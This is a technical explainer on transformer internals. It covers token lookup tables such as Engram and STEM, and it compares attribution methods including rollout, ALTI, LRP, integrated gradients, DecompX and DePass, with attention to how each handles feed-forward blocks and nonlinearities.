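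There are far too many three-token sequences to give each its own row. Engram first merges variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", and then uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any sequence into a row number. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram looks up each sequence in eight tables with different rules, which makes it unlikely that two sequences coincide in all of them. It joins the rows into one vector e and computes from it a vector k, for checking against the context, and a vector v, for adding to the stream. With h as the current stream and d as its width, the model adds roughly

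σ(Norm(h) · Norm(k) / √d) × v

where σ is the logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. (The full module also mixes in nearby positions.) The tokens alone decide which rows the model retrieves, and the context decides how much of the result it uses. In examples from the trained model, this gate opened at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

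To find the best balance between experts and tables, the team moved unused capacity from experts to tables while keeping the model's total and active parameters fixed. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.725 with experts only and 1.711 with about a fifth of this capacity in tables. Tables could replace experts for 60% of the capacity with about the same loss as experts only, but replacing more raised the loss.

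The team then compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer and no tables. The other had 55 routed experts per layer and 5.7 billion parameters in tables at layers 2 and 15.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about less-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
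| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Scores improved least on PopQA and TriviaQA, which test factual recall. This suggests that the tables' main benefit was not extra room for facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tables reduce the amount of processing the early layers have to do. In an example they cite, a language model needed six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to Diana, Princess of Wales. A model that can look up the phrase can use those layers for other processing.

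When they switched off the tables in the trained model, it kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. However, the model had never run without its tables in training, and without them it might fail to recognize a name even if the facts about it are stored elsewhere. The model with only experts, which never had tables, scored nearly as well as the intact model on TriviaQA, so its experts and attention evidently stored what it needed.

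Engram also works best at a different depth from product-key memory. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module helped most in layer 2 and less in later layers. Its address comes from the tokens without any earlier computation, although one round of attention seems to help the gate.

Large released models now use such tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, again in blocks 2 and 15, and *NGM* (2026) lists a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Lngram v2* (2026) computes its table addresses from the model's internal vectors instead of the tokens, so the choice of row can also depend on context.

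### A table inside the block

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replace just one of the three matrices in a gated block. For the current token t, the block computes

FF(x) = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊗ U[t])W_down

where U[t] is a row in a table with one entry per token and per memory cell. Each memory coefficient is now the product of a number that depends on context and a number fixed for the token. This makes it possible to compare what happens when the token table takes over different parts of the coefficient. The results for models with 350 million parameters, averaged over eight tests, were:

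| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37B | 0.37B | 49.7 |
| Table replaces W_up in a third of blocks | 1.14B | 0.35B | 50.9 |
| Table replaces W_gate in a third of blocks | 1.14B | 0.35B | 49.1 |
| Table replaces W_up in half of blocks | 1.85B | 0.34B | 54.2 |
| Table replaces W_up in all blocks but the first | 3.25B | 0.30B | 53.4 |

Replacing W_up improved the average score, but replacing the gate lowered it slightly below the ordinary model's. Sadhukhan and colleagues explain that the gate has to select cells according to context, which a token table cannot do. When they kept W_up and added the table's entries to its output, the score was 50.6, no better than with the table alone. So a block may need only one input that depends on context.

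These differences are small and uneven across tests. About four-fifths of the increase from 50.9 to 54.2 comes from two of the eight tests. The models with tables also have at least three times as many total parameters as the ordinary one. A mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, scored 50.6. At 1 billion parameters, replacing W_up in a third of the blocks raised the score only from 55.8 to 56.6.

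Sadhukhan's team changed some answers by swapping table rows. When they gave the model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" but replaced the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany", "Berlin" became more likely than "Madrid". The rows help determine which country the model writes about but, as with ROME, the result does not show where the fact is stored. The rows might only identify the country, while other parts of the model supply its capital.

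### From redesigned models to ordinary ones

The 12% rise in perplexity in MemoryLLM is only a rough measure of what context contributes to ordinary feed-forward blocks. It could be too low because the attention blocks trained alongside the tables and may have learned to do work that feed-forward blocks normally do. It could also be too high because attention is the only part of MemoryLLM that processes the residual stream, so removing context from the feed-forward blocks also removes processing steps.

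These models seem to divide the work differently from ordinary ones. When the Apple team removed one feed-forward block at a time from MemoryLLM, removing one of the first few did the most harm, and removing a later one did little. In the ordinary model, removing an early or late block did more harm than removing a middle one. In Engram, the vectors at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without tables. A token table that works well in a redesigned model therefore shows that token lookup can do part of the job, but an ordinary model may do the same job in another way.

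## How attribution methods come to leave the feed-forward block out

Disabling feed-forward blocks can badly damage a model's predictions, yet many methods for scoring input words leave these blocks out. Some methods calculate each word's share of the vector that enters the block and assume that the share is the same in the vector that leaves it. Others count the block's output as a contribution to the prediction but don't trace that contribution back to words. The first kind of omission is harder to notice because the words' shares can still add up to 100%, whereas the second visibly leaves part of the prediction unassigned to any word.

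### Attention weights and rollout

Attention weights are a natural starting point because they already look like an explanation. Each head's weights form a table with a row for every output position and a column for every input position, and each row sums to one. The simplest attention map is this table, or the average of these tables over a layer's heads. But above the first layer, a position's vector no longer represents a single word, because attention has already mixed in information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the weights were almost uniform above layer 3.

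Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the mixing back to the input words. Let W be a layer's attention map, averaged over heads. The attention block adds its output to the residual stream, so each position also keeps what it already had. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by adding the identity matrix I, and they halve the result so that the rows still sum to one:

A = (W + I)/2

The rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers. Suppose a text has two words, and the second position gives the first word a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. Halving turns these into 0.3 and 0.1. If the first position can attend only to itself, the first word's share of the second position after two layers is

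0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

Layer 2 copies the 0.1 from the first position, and the second position had already picked up the rest in layer 1.

Rollout assumes that each layer mixes words linearly, in proportion to the attention weights, and its formula has no term for the feed-forward block. Abnar and Zuidema mention the block only as a complication in following a single head, because it mixes the outputs of different heads. They also warn that their approach makes many simplifying assumptions. Their second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each word to a given position. It uses the same network of attention links, so it also omits the block.

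A rollout map is also the same whichever output word we want to explain, so "Dogs" gets the same score whether we are explaining "cats" or any other possible next word. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes a method that starts from a chosen output, passes credit backwards to score every attention head, and then combines these scores through the network of attention links. The result depends on the chosen output, but the last stage, from heads to words, still uses only the attention links.

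### Adding value vectors, the residual stream and normalization

A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. An attention head's output is a weighted sum, α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + …, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector at a position after the head's learned matrices have transformed it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring each position by the length of αf(x) instead of by α. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 then scores lower (0.09) than one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 (0.2). This method is called norm-based analysis because a vector's length is also called its norm.

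Earlier studies of BERT had found that many attention heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in the input. Kobayashi's team found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (correlation −0.69), so it contributes very little to these heads' output. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

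A year later, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the residual stream and the normalization that follows attention in BERT. The residual stream is easy to include because it adds the position's old vector to that position's own contribution. Normalization divides the sum by one number, so the analysis divides each position's contribution by the same number. The attention block's output is then a sum of one vector per input position, plus a constant.

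They used this sum to measure how much of each output comes from other positions. The measure takes the length of the other positions' combined contribution and divides it by that length plus the length of the position's own contribution. On Wikipedia text, the averages for BERT and its later variant RoBERTa were:

| What the analysis includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
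| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual stream | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row follows rollout's rule, which fixes mixing's share of the output at half. In these models the vector already in the residual stream is much longer than what attention adds to it, so the rule overstates mixing by a factor of more than two. The estimated share fell from nearly all of the output to less than a fifth as the analysis included more of the attention block. That is good reason to expect the feed-forward block to matter as well, but Kobayashi's team left it for future work.

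### GlobEnc and ALTI

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to the residual connection and normalization that follow the feed-forward block in BERT, and multiplies the resulting maps across layers as rollout does. Its subtitle refers to "the Whole Encoder Layer", but Modarressi and colleagues say they left out the feed-forward block's own contribution because they could not derive a linear decomposition of its activation function. The block still affects the divisor in the second normalization, but that divisor is the same for every word at a given position, so it cannot change the words' relative shares there.

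Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept to the attention block but changed how they score each contribution. They had two objections to using a vector's length. It ignores whether the vector points towards the output or away from it, and a few unusually large entries can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution t is to the full output y:

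credit = max(0, |y| − |y − t|)

Here the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI rescales the credits to sum to one and then multiplies the maps across layers.

For example, if one word contributes (4, 1) and another (−1, 2), the output is (3, 3) and |y| is 6. The distances from the output are 3 and 5, which leaves credits of 3 and 1, or 75% and 25%. By length, the shares would be 65% and 35%. The second word gets less credit under ALTI than by length because part of its contribution has the opposite sign to the output. This is arguably a better account of the attention block, but ALTI skips the feed-forward block just as rollout does.

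These methods are appealing partly because they are fast. Modarressi and colleagues computed all their attention-based maps for 256 short texts in five seconds. A gradient method took about two hours, but it takes the feed-forward block into account because it measures how each vector leaving a layer depends on each vector entering it.

### Counting the block without tracing it

ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, starts by splitting the logit of a chosen word into the terms that each block and the embedding add to it. The method divides each attention term among the positions that attention read from. It then uses ALTI's maps to divide each position's part among the input words. In an example from the paper, attention adds 10 to the logit of "time" from the second position and 4 from the third. The word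 "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the one at the third, so its score is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6

Each feed-forward block at the final position also has a term in the logit. ALTI-Logit counts this term and stops there. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, summarize the result as follows, ignoring constant terms:

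word scores + feed-forward terms = logit

The attribution is complete only if it includes both groups, but a chart that colours the input words shows only one of them. Suppose the logit of "cats" is 10, with 4 attributed to "Dogs", 2 to "chase" and 4 to the feed-forward blocks. The chart would make "Dogs" look twice as important as "chase", even if the blocks added their 4 entirely because of "chase", which would bring its total to 6.

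ALTI-Logit also skips feed-forward blocks in earlier layers, because ALTI's maps leave them out. When an early block adds facts to a name's vector and attention later copies them to the end of the prompt, the logit terms include those facts. But the method divides those terms among the words as if the early block had left every word's share unchanged.

Ferrando and colleagues split each feed-forward block's term into one term per memory cell. One cell consistently favoured singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". Another cell favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those". The word "this" presumably activated the first cell, but ALTI-Logit does not count the cell's contribution towards the score for "this".

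### Early relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's credit among its inputs, usually in proportion to what each contributed. The total credit should stay the same from layer to layer, which amounts to requiring completeness at every step.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) examined where a simpler method, multiplying each input by its gradient, fails to preserve the total credit in a transformer. They identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes and fixed both by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. They gave the feed-forward block no rule of its own. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of LRP for transformers, including this one, did not redistribute credit through the block's activation function.

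Ali and colleagues themselves say they use the ordinary gradient in all other layers. If so, credit passes through the activation, but the total may change. An active ReLU unit passes back exactly the credit it receives. A GELU unit with an input of 1 passes back about 1.29 times as much as it receives, and one with an input of −1 passes back about half as much with the sign reversed. The omission is therefore narrower than in rollout and concerns a single step inside the block.

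### Why the sum breaks

All of these methods try to write a vector as a sum with one part per word. Multiplying by a matrix preserves such a sum, but applying an activation function g generally does not, as the earlier example of "Dogs" and "to" showed:

g(a + b) ≠ g(a) + g(b)

Kobayashi and colleagues, in their 2023 work on feed-forward blocks, give this as the reason that norm-based analysis had excluded them.

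Gated blocks have this problem even without an activation function, because they multiply two readings. Suppose word A contributes 2 to a cell's gate reading and 0 to its other reading, while word B contributes 0 to the gate reading and 3 to the other. The product is 6 with both words but 0 with either word alone, so a word-by-word calculation would miss the cell's entire effect.

The feed-forward block's nonlinearity makes attribution harder, but it doesn't fully justify leaving the block out, because attention is nonlinear too. Attention weights come from a softmax over match scores between positions, so changing a word changes the weights. Norm-based analysis, ALTI and the LRP of Ali's team get their sums by holding these weights and the normalization divisors fixed at their actual values. We could treat the activation function similarly by fixing the ratio of each unit's output to its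 input, so excluding the block is partly a choice about which nonlinear steps to simplify.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. They argue that every such method makes assumptions and that studies should report them. For rollout, norm-based analysis, ALTI and GlobEnc, one assumption would be that feed-forward blocks leave each word's share unchanged.

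Other approaches avoid the assumption. The most direct is to remove one word, run the whole model again and record how much the output changes. This accounts for every component but needs a separate run for each word, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider too computationally demanding for large models (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a score called Value Zeroing that covers the whole layer instead of the attention block alone. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply integrated gradients to the attention and feed-forward steps separately and combine the results.

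### A block that mixes no positions

The best argument for skipping the feed-forward block is that it never moves information between positions. By the time the block runs, attention would seem to have determined which words matter at "chase". ALTI-Logit relies on this idea, according to Arras and colleagues.

The argument is right that the feed-forward block cannot give a share to a word that has contributed nothing to the vector entering the block. But the block can still reweight the words that attention has already mixed into that vector.

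Suppose attention has produced the vector (3, 2) at some position, with (3, 0) coming from word A and (0, 2) from word B. By length, A leads by 60% to 40%. The feed-forward block has one ReLU cell with the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 4). The match between (3, 2) and the key is 2, so the cell adds 2 × (0, 4) = (0, 8) to the residual stream. A's part of the vector has no match with the key, so this addition is entirely due to B. (The example leaves out normalization.)

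| | From word A | From word B | Shares by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector entering the block | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 60% and 40% |
| Added by the cell | (0, 0) | (0, 8) | 0% and 100% |
| Vector leaving the block | (3, 0) | (0, 10) | 23% and 77% |

B now leads by a wide margin, although the feed-forward block reads no other position. If the cell's value were (0, −1), it would add (0, −2) and cancel B's contribution, leaving A with 100%. A norm-based map of the attention block would show 60% for A and 40% for B in both cases. When a method multiplies such maps across layers, the error also spreads to every later position that attends to this one.

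Credit is easy to assign in this example because only B's contribution matches the key. If we instead set the key to (1, 1) and subtract 4 before the ReLU, the two words together give 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the cell is active. Either word alone would leave it at zero, so both are necessary, and their shares of the credit depend on the rule we choose for dividing it.

The example shows only that a feed-forward block can reverse the ranking of two words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these blocks do change words' shares in BERT and GPT-2, though later steps partly undo the changes.

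### What attention-only maps can still answer

Maps that leave out the feed-forward block can still show how attention itself behaves, including which positions a head reads from and how much it collects from them. The finding about BERT's separator token, for example, concerns what attention heads add to the residual stream, so it holds regardless of what the feed-forward block does afterwards.

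Attention in translation models can also indicate which source word corresponds to each translated word, which people can check. In a German-to-English example from Kobayashi's 2020 study, the model had just read "a" and was about to produce "student". Heads in earlier layers focused on "ein", the German for "a", while those in later layers focused on "Schüler", the German for "student". Accounting for the lengths of the vectors made such alignments more accurate than using attention weights alone.

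Attention terms can also show which heads directly raise a given word's logit. Given a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should predict "Evelyn". Ferrando's team found heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small that raised the logit of the correct name, and others that lowered it, which agreed with earlier work on the same heads. Feed-forward blocks may have helped shape the inputs to these heads, but that doesn't change what each head adds to the logit.

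Such maps are harder to use for deciding which word determined a prediction. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the subject of the missing verb was "article", but the plural noun "systems" came just before the verb. The model correctly chose a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" flipped its answer. Rollout gave fairly high scores to both nouns. Those scores may accurately record what reached the position where the model makes its prediction, but they do not show how the model used the two nouns there.

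You et al. point to a more extreme case. Earlier research had found that transformers can perform surprisingly well when their learned attention patterns are replaced with fixed ones that do not depend on the text. If all of a model's attention patterns were fixed, its rollout map would be the same for any two sentences of equal length, even if the model gave them opposite answers.

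## Rules for carrying credit through the nonlinearity

Multiplying a sum of per-word parts by either matrix of a feed-forward block gives another sum of per-word parts, so carrying credit through the block only requires a rule for the nonlinearity between the matrices. Suppose word j contributes xⱼ to the match between the incoming vector and a memory cell's key. The total match is s = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, and the memory coefficient is g(s), where g is the activation function. A rule turns the contributions into credits c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and is complete if the credits add up to g(s). Each word's part of the cell's output is then the word's credit times the cell's value.

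### Integrated gradients and the slope rule

In their 2023 work on feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues applied integrated gradients to this one step. They start from a baseline where every contribution is zero, scale all contributions up together, and average the slope of g along the way:

cⱼ = xⱼ × ∫₀¹ g′(a·s) da

Here a runs from 0 to 1, and a·s is the total match when every contribution is at a fraction a of its actual size. The integral has a simple solution. The derivative of g(a·s) with respect to a is s × g′(a·s), so the integral equals (g(s) − g(0))/s. ReLU, GELU and Swish all turn 0 into 0, which leaves

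cⱼ = xⱼ × g(s)/s

The rule multiplies every contribution by g(s)/s, the slope of the line from the origin to (s, g(s)). Since the contributions add up to s, the credits add up to g(s).

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) reaches the same formula without an integral. For each cell and each input, it replaces the activation function with the straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for that input. The derivation shows that the two rules give identical credits at a single activation, although *DecompX* describes its rule as an approximation and Kobayashi's team calls it a "coarse linear approximation", in contrast to their own exact method.

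Modarressi and colleagues also assume that the activation function never decreases. GELU decreases over part of its negative range, but they ignore this because the values there are small. Completeness depends only on g(0) = 0, not on this assumption.

The closed form also reduces computation. Kobayashi and colleagues evaluated the integral numerically and warned that their method would require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. With the formula, each cell needs only one division, although storing a separate vector for every pair of positions still takes a lot of memory.

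### Relevance propagation

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, derive from two requirements the basic rule by which layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards. A unit's inputs must share its credit in proportion to their terms in a first-order Taylor expansion around zero, and the shares must add up to what the unit received. For a plain sum, those terms are the contributions themselves, so a match with credit R passes on

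Rⱼ = R × xⱼ/s

Implementations usually add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the epsilon rule its name. At the activation function, relevance propagation uses the identity rule, which gives the function's input the same credit as its output. If the cell's credit is its whole output, g(s), the two steps give word j the credit g(s) × xⱼ/s, the same as the slope rule.

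Arras and colleagues proved that a small change to gradient times input gives the same result. The ordinary version of that method uses the slope of the curve at the actual input:

cⱼ = xⱼ × g′(s)

These credits add up to s × g′(s), which generally differs from g(s). Arras's team replaces g with multiplication by g(s)/s, which the software is told to treat as a constant. The model's output stays the same, but the slope the software computes is now g(s)/s, so the credits add up to g(s). The backward pass no longer divides credit by s, so it needs no ε.

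### Different splits of one cell's output

Suppose word A contributes +3 to a cell's match and word B contributes −2, so the total match s is 1. The cell's coefficient is then 1 with ReLU and 0.84 with GELU. The slope rule assigns A and B credits of 3 and −2 with ReLU, and 2.52 and −1.68 with GELU. Each pair adds up to the cell's coefficient, but many other splits would too.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, keep the cell's coefficient at its actual value and divide it with a softmax over the contributions:

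cⱼ = g(s) × exp(xⱼ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

Word A then gets 99.3% of the coefficient and word B gets 0.7%. Lee and Millan Arias suggest another rule for sums, which divides credit in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. Here that gives word A 60% and word B 40%.

Shapley values are also complete. They average each word's effect on the output over the possible orders of adding the words one at a time. If A comes first, the ReLU output rises from 0 to 3, and B then lowers it by 2. If B comes first, the output stays at 0, and A then raises it by 1. The averages are 2 for A and −1 for B.

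| Rule | ReLU: A | ReLU: B | GELU: A | GELU: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, slope rule, relevance propagation | 3 | −2 | 2.52 | −1.68 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | 3.25 | −2.17 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −1 | 1.94 | −1.10 |
| Split by absolute size | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| DePass | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.836 | 0.006 |

Gradient times input fails completeness only with GELU, where its credits add up to 1.08 instead of 0.84. The other four answers satisfy completeness but differ even on whether B helped or hurt.

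Each of the remaining rules has a drawback. The slope rule captures B's negative effect on the cell, but its credits can be far larger than the output they explain. If A contributes 3 and B contributes −2.99, a ReLU cell has a coefficient of 0.01, but the rule assigns credits of 3 and −2.99.

DePass never assigns more total credit than the cell's output, but it gives B positive credit even though B lowers the match. The shares also depend on the scale of the contributions. If both contributions shrink to a tenth of their size, to 0.3 and −0.2, the split changes from 99% and 1% to 62% and 38%. A word that contributes nothing to the match also gets a share, because e⁰ is 1. If we add eight such words to the original example, together they get 28% of the credit.

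Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is heuristic in origin and justify it by its results. On factual prompts, masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 81%, compared with 59% for a linear split.

Kobayashi and colleagues considered Shapley values but found them too slow. On a very small BERT model, they took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token text, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short texts, both methods gave similar estimates of how much each component changes the attention map. But this comparison covered whole maps in a tiny model, so individual words could still get quite different credits, as A and B do here.

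### Products in gated blocks

A gated cell has the coefficient m = Swish(p) × q, where p is its gate reading and q its other reading. Kobayashi's team lists SwiGLU among the functions that its decomposition covers, but the derivation is for a function of one sum, and a gated cell's coefficient depends on two. The slope rule can carry credit through Swish, but the multiplication needs a separate rule.

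Gradient times input gives each factor of a product credit for the whole product, so the total is twice what it should be. AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation from 2024, gives each factor half. Arras and colleagues describe this rule for products in general. If we apply it to a gated cell and then divide each half among the words in proportion to their contributions, word j gets

cⱼ = (m/2) × (pⱼ/p + qⱼ/q)

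where pⱼ and qⱼ are its contributions to the two readings.

In the earlier example of a gated cell, word A supplied the whole gate reading of 2 and word B the whole other reading of 3. Swish turns 2 into 1.76, and multiplying by 3 gives an m of 5.28. Each word gets half, or 2.64, which seems fair because neither would produce any output alone.

We could instead hold one factor constant, as Ali and colleagues do with attention weights. Fixing the gate gives all 5.28 to B, and fixing the other reading gives it all to A. Holding one factor constant makes more sense for attention, where one factor sets how much of a vector to copy and the other is the vector itself. In a gated cell, both readings come from the same vector, and both can carry information about the words.

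Integrated gradients divides a plain product of two readings equally if the baseline is zero. When Swish is applied to one reading, it gives A 2.94 and B 2.34, because Swish grows more than proportionally to its input over this range. The three rules that coincide in a classic block therefore no longer do so in a gated one. DePass also requires a choice, because its formula has one match per cell. Hong's team tested it on Llama and Qwen models, whose cells have two readings, and either could go into the softmax.

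AttnLRP also applies the half-and-half rule in attention, where the model multiplies attention weights by value vectors. Half the credit goes to the weights and then back through the softmax that produced them. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input, which isn't complete. Arras and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output acts like a constant that no input accounts for.

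### Cells that a word keeps silent

Now suppose A still contributes +3 but B contributes −4. The match is −1, so a ReLU cell stays off and the slope g(s)/s is zero. Both words get zero credit, even though removing B would switch the cell on with a coefficient of 3. If the cell's value favours "cats", B stops the cell from promoting "cats", but the explanation doesn't show this.

DePass gives zeros too, because there is no output to divide. Arras and colleagues consider this reasonable for relevance propagation, since a cell with zero output contributes nothing to later layers. Zeros are a fair result if we want to know what the output consists of, but they don't show which words to change to get a different output.

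GELU helps only a little. Its output at −1 is −0.16, and the slope rule assigns 0.48 to A and −0.63 to B. Removing B would raise the output by 3.16, about five times the size of B's credit. Ordinary gradient times input does worse, assigning −0.25 to A and 0.33 to B. The signs are reversed because GELU is decreasing at −1.

Completeness doesn't require both credits to be zero. Shapley values for the ReLU cell also add up to zero, but they are 1.5 for A and −1.5 for B, because in one of the two orders A is added first and switches the cell on, then B switches it off. Integrated gradients gives both zero because it scales the two contributions together from zero, so the match goes straight from 0 to −1 and never becomes positive. If the baseline already includes A's contribution of 3 and only B is missing, integrated gradients gives B a credit of −3, the full change. But someone has to choose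 which contributions the baseline includes, and a real cell receives them from many words.

At least half the cells in a layer of Geva's ReLU model are silent on typical inputs. Many of them presumably had no word pushing them towards activity. The slope rule gives zeros to these cells and also to silent cells that some word did push towards activity, so we cannot use its credits to work out how many cells were close to contributing.

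### Constants and normalization

The rules that agree on one activation still treat constant terms differently. Suppose a block consists of the original ReLU cell, with contributions of 3 from A and −2 from B, and adds a constant of 1, so the match is 2. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the constant as an additional input, so A gets a credit of 3, B gets −2 and the constant gets 1. In relevance propagation, the constant also receives a share of the credit, so the word scores add up to the logit only if the model has no constant terms.

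DecompX divides the constant among the words. If b is a vector of constants and zₖ is word k's part of the vector it is added to, word k gets the fraction

|b · zₖ| / (|b · z₁| + |b · z₂| + … + |b · zₙ|)

In the example, A gets 0.6 of the constant and B gets 0.4, so their credits become 3.6 and −1.6. The credits now add up to the whole output, but A has gained credit for something no word caused. Modarressi and colleagues chose this formula partly because preliminary tests supported it, and say that other ways of dividing the constant are possible. In one example from their paper, the division left the words' ranking unchanged but moved the zero point, which decides whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

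Normalization is a more serious problem for gradient times input. Doubling the stream that enters the final normalization does not change the normalized vector (apart from a tiny effect from the constant that prevents division by zero). Scaling the stream therefore does not change the logit, so the gradient-times-input scores for the stream's entries add up to zero, however large the logit is. DecompX, DePass and relevance propagation avoid this by holding the divisor constant.

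### Carrying vectors through the whole model

DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input word at every position. The vector at position i is always the sum

xᵢ = xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + … + xᵢₙ

where xᵢₖ is the part due to word k. At the start, the vector at position i belongs entirely to word i. Each layer of BERT then updates the parts as follows:

1. Attention multiplies every part by the learned matrices and by the attention weights from the ordinary run. For each word, it adds up the parts that arrive from different positions.
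2. The residual stream adds each word's old part to its new one, and normalization divides all parts by the same number.
3. The feed-forward block multiplies each part by the first matrix, applies the slope g(s)/s cell by cell, and multiplies by the second matrix.
4. The block's output joins the stream, followed by another normalization.

After each step, the parts still add up to the model's own vector.

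Modarressi and colleagues used versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to classify text. In these models, a small network called the classification head classifies the text using the vector of a special token at the start. This head has two layers with an activation function between them, so the slope rule applies again. Each word gets a score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

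Including the classification head lets a word count for one class and against another. In one example, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GlobEnc and ALTI, which leave out the classification head, gave weight to the words "or bolted". According to DecompX, those words mattered for a different answer, that the sentences contradict each other.

Keeping whole vectors also preserves information that rollout loses by reducing each word's contribution to a single number in every layer. In the earlier example, where the vector is the sum of (3, 0) from word A and (0, 2) from word B, those numbers are 60% and 40%. If the next layer uses only the second entry, everything it uses comes from B, but we can see this only from the vectors.

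The model is linear apart from its constants once the attention weights, divisors and slopes are all fixed, so we can carry either vectors forwards or credit backwards and get the same result. DecompX and the version of relevance propagation that fixes attention weights should therefore give the same word scores, except for how they treat constants. Relevance propagation needs one backward pass for each output we want to explain. DecompX covers all outputs in a single forward pass but has to store 10,000 vectors per layer for a text of 100 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the lengths of the parts within each layer and compare the resulting attention maps before and after each component, but they do not follow credit to the final output.

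DePass also carries vectors forwards with fixed attention weights, but uses its softmax split at every cell. Hong and colleagues start from words, from the outputs of individual attention heads or memory cells in a chosen layer, or from the part of the stream that lies along a chosen set of directions, and follow each part to the logit.

Applying integrated gradients to a whole model differs from applying it at each activation. Attention weights and divisors change as the input moves from the baseline to the text, so the equivalence with relevance propagation no longer holds.

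*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods of this kind for scoring attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a task. Both multiply the change in a component's output between two prompts by a measure of its influence. To measure influence, one averages gradients along the path between the prompts, and the other uses relevance propagation. Across five models, their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The methods differ in more than their rule at the activation, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most, but the choice of method clearly affects which components look important.

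### Integrated gradients between modules

LIG applies integrated gradients to a whole step of a layer rather than to a single activation, so it needs no separate rule for each operation within the step. Suzuki and colleagues divide a layer of BERT into two steps. The attention step runs from the vectors entering the layer to the output of each attention head. The feed-forward step runs from the head outputs at a position to the vector leaving the layer, and includes the feed-forward block and both normalizations.

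Integrated gradients needs a single number to explain, but each step produces a vector. LIG therefore measures the distance between the vector and what the step would produce at the baseline. It rescales the scores in each step to add up to one, multiplies them along every path and sums over the heads. For the influence of position i on position j, this gives

share of i = sum over heads of (share of i in the head) × (share of the head in the output)

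Suppose "Dogs" has an 80% share in one head and 10% in another, and the feed-forward step gives the first head a 25% share and the second 75%. The share of "Dogs" is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 27.5%.

To check the result, Suzuki's team also applied integrated gradients to the whole layer at once. The agreement between the two calculations depended mainly on the attention baseline and hardly on the feed-forward baseline. They agreed best when the attention baseline gave every position the vector of the position being explained. That baseline makes a position's own contribution zero by definition, so the team had to estimate it separately.

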